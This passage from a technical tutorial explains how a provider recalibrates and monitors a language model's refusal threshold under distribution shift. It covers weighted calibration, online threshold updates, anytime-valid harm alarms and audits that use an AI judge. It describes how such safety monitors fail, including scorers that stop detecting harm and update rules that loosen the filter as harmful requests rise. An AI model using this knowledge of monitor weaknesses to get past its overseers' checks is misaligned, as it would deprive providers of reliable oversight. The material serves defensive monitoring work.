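If the provider knows how traffic has changed, it may be able to reuse its old calibration data. Each request gets a weight equal to its probability under the new traffic divided by its probability under the old.

Suppose horror fiction made up 50 of the 999 calibration requests, or 5%, and now makes up 20% of traffic. Each horror request gets a weight of 0.20/0.05 = 4, and every other request gets 0.80/0.95 = 0.84. If the old threshold refused 15 of the 50 horror requests and 34 of the other 949, the expected refusal rate has risen from 4.9% to 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 3.6%, or 8.9%. The provider raises the threshold until the weighted rate is back within budget. Because the weights are uneven, the 999 requests give only about as much precision as 680 equally weighted ones.

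Gibbs and Candès (2021) note in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* that this method requires the weights to be known or very accurately estimated, and the relation between inputs and outcomes to stay the same. Here, that means the new horror requests must resemble the old ones. If the new users write much more graphic scenes, the correction will be too small.

When only the mix of groups changes, setting a separate threshold for each group avoids the need for weights. If the system refuses 5% of horror requests and 5% of all other requests, it refuses 5% of any mixture of the two. Gibbs and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for shifts specified in advance.

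For a new model, the weight of an old response is its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. These ratios quickly become extreme for long texts. If the new model gives each of 500 tokens a probability just 2% higher, the response gets a weight of about 20,000. Prinster and colleagues cap the ratio and enforce the cap with rejection sampling, which discards some of the new model's responses. A low cap reproduces the old model, while a high one leaves the new model almost unchanged. They calibrate the cap on the old model's labelled data, starting with low, cautious values and moving up.

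This lets a provider introduce a model gradually without first collecting unsafe responses from it, but every discarded response requires another draw. It also assumes that the requests haven't changed. For a chatbot, it is usually simpler to generate new responses to the old prompts and label those.

### Updating a threshold online

When the shift is unknown, the provider can adjust the threshold as requests arrive. Gibbs and Candès developed their update rule for prediction sets, but it works for refusals too. Let aₜ be the share of calibration scores that lie above the current threshold, α the target refusal rate, and eₜ equal to 1 if the system refuses request t and 0 otherwise. The next share is

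- aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + γ(α − eₜ),

where γ is the step size. With α = 5%, γ = 0.005 (the value Gibbs and Candès used) and a starting share of 5%, there are two possible updates:

- after a refusal, the share falls to 0.05 + 0.005 × (0.05 − 1) = 4.525%;
- after any other outcome, it rises to 0.05 + 0.005 × 0.05 = 5.025%.

With 999 calibration scores, one refusal moves the threshold from about the 50th highest score to the 45th. Moving it back takes 19 requests without a refusal.

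For any pattern of traffic, the average refusal rate over T requests differs from the target by at most (max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + γ)/(γT). In this example the bound is 191/T, or 1.9 percentage points after 10,000 requests and 0.19 after 100,000. The bound covers only the long-run average, so a system could refuse everyone on Mondays and almost nobody on other days and still have an average close to the target.

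Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on stock-market volatility with a 90% coverage target. A fixed calibration failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the updated version stayed near its target over two-year windows.

A larger step size responds faster but makes the threshold less stable. The 2021 paper's results on how closely the method tracks the best setting relied on strong assumptions, including that the size of the shift is known. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) drops these assumptions, and its method adapts to changes in the size of the shift.

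Applying the rule to refusals is dangerous because when harmful requests increase, so do refusals, and the rule then makes the filter more lenient. In the example, eleven refusals in a row push the share below zero, and the system then refuses nothing for at least the next ten requests. The provider therefore needs a ceiling on the threshold, derived from its harm limit. If the ceiling prevents the system from meeting its refusal budget, a person should decide which limit to relax.

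An update based on harm moves the threshold in the safer direction. Timans and colleagues describe rolling risk control, which extends the rule to other bounded losses. With a 0.5% harm limit, each unsafe response shown would tighten the filter by 0.995γ, and each request without one would relax it by 0.005γ. This works only if a stricter setting reduces the loss, and it needs a label for every response shown. If reviewers label one response in a hundred, the threshold adapts about a hundred times more slowly.

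### Alarms that allow constant checking

Repeated tests accumulate false alarms in the same way as tests of many thresholds. If a provider tests its harm rate every week and each independent test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 93%. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, instead use confidence bounds that hold at all times simultaneously. Their system raises an alarm when

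- lower bound on the live risk > upper bound on the risk before release + tolerance.

The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the failure probabilities allowed for the two bounds. The provider can also compare the lower bound with a fixed limit, such as a 1% harm rate. Labels may arrive late or in batches.

The tolerance keeps harmless shifts from triggering alarms. Podkopaev and Ramdas took a network that reads handwritten digits and tested it on images altered in several ways. Moving the digits within the image looked like the mildest change to a human eye, but it was the only one that consistently harmed accuracy. A monitor that checks only whether the requests have changed could therefore raise alarms about harmless changes.

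Timans and colleagues use a betting scheme to monitor the current risk. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each audited response by

- 1 + λ(z − ε),

where z is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, ε is the harm limit, and λ is the size of the bet. With ε = 1% and λ = 2, a safe response multiplies the stake by 0.98 and an unsafe one by 2.98. If the true harm rate is 1%, the expected multiplier is 0.99 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 2.98 = 1, so the stake has no tendency to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 10 is then at most 10%.

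Three unsafe responses in 100 bring the stake to 3.7, while four bring it to 11.3 and raise the alarm. If the harm rate rises to 3% at the start of monitoring, the alarm goes off after about 175 audited responses. The guarantee covers only one threshold over time, so it doesn't apply if a provider monitors twenty thresholds and keeps switching to one without an alarm.

A long safe period makes this monitor slow to detect a later rise in harm. After 500 audited responses with a 0.5% harm rate, the stake has typically shrunk to about 0.0007, and detecting a rise to 3% takes about 730 responses instead of 175. The average harm rate since launch also reacts slowly. If the rate is 0.5% for six months and then jumps to 2%, the average doesn't reach 1% for another three months.

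The provider can start a new test at every audited response and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. Podkopaev and Ramdas explain that if each test is allowed a false-alarm probability of δ, false alarms are at least 1/δ audited responses apart on average. Setting δ to 10% would guarantee an average gap of only ten responses, so the provider needs something like 0.1%, which guarantees a thousand. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) analyses a related method whose expected detection delay is shorter for larger increases in risk.

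### Auditing refused and shown responses

The provider can track refusal and resample rates without labels, but needs labels to measure harm rates. A falling refusal rate could mean that the new model is safer or that the scorer no longer detects harm, and the provider can only tell which by labelling the responses shown to users. The system also has to store withheld responses so that the provider can label them and measure how many refusals were mistakes.

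Both samples should be random, and weighted if reviewers check some scores more often than others. User reports can't replace these samples, because someone who wanted a harmful answer has no reason to report it. Auditing refusals also guards against abuse by operators. In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser (2025) shows that an operator can manipulate a model's uncertainty to deny service while keeping its accuracy high, and proposes calibration audits as part of the defence.

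An automated judge can make the labels go further. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few human labels with many from a model. In its simplest form, their estimate is

- the judge's rate on unlabelled responses + (the human rate − the judge's rate) on labelled ones.

Suppose the judge flags 1.5% of 100,000 responses. In a separate sample of 2,000, it flags 1.8% and reviewers find 0.8% unsafe. The estimated harm rate is 1.5% + (0.8% − 1.8%) = 0.5%. The human labels correct for the judge's errors, so a poor judge doesn't bias the estimate, but it does make the estimate less precise and delay the alarm.

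Zhang, Cai and colleagues tested the method on a small question-answering model, with one human label and 15 model labels at each step. They introduced harder questions at step 200, and the average error rate crossed its limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 using human labels alone. With GPT-4.1 as the judge and an adjustable weight on its labels, the alarm came at about step 450. These tests allowed up to a 25% probability of a false alarm, and allowing less would lengthen the delays.

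### Responding to a change

A provider should keep a stricter refusal threshold ready for when harm rises. Switching to it can't raise the overall harm rate on the same traffic if the diversity threshold is unchanged. A stricter threshold helps little if the scorer no longer detects harm, in which case the provider should go back to the last version that passed its release test.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Action |
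|---|---|---|
| Refusals rise, and audits find mostly harmful responses among them | More harmful requests | Keep the threshold, stop any automatic loosening and review the refusal budget |
| Refusals rise, and audits find mostly harmless responses among them | New kind of traffic or a changed scorer | Check the scorer version, then recalibrate on recent requests |
| Refusals fall suddenly | Model or prompt update, or a scorer fault | Audit shown responses at once, and use the stricter threshold until the results are in |
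| The harm monitor raises an alarm | New traffic, a riskier model or a weaker scorer | Fall back to the stricter threshold or the last tested version, then recalibrate with new labels |
| One group has far more refusals than others | Scorer errors in that language or topic, or more harmful requests | Label the group's refusals, correct the scorer, and set a separate threshold if there is enough data |
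| Refusals rise per request but not per conversation | Users rewording after a refusal | Audit the first refusals for mistakes, and include retries in the next calibration set |
| Resamples rise while refusals stay level | A less varied model, or more questions with one right answer | Check which prompts the diversity rule covers, then recalibrate its threshold |
| The provider plans to change the model, prompt or scorer | None yet | Recalibrate and repeat the release test before switching |
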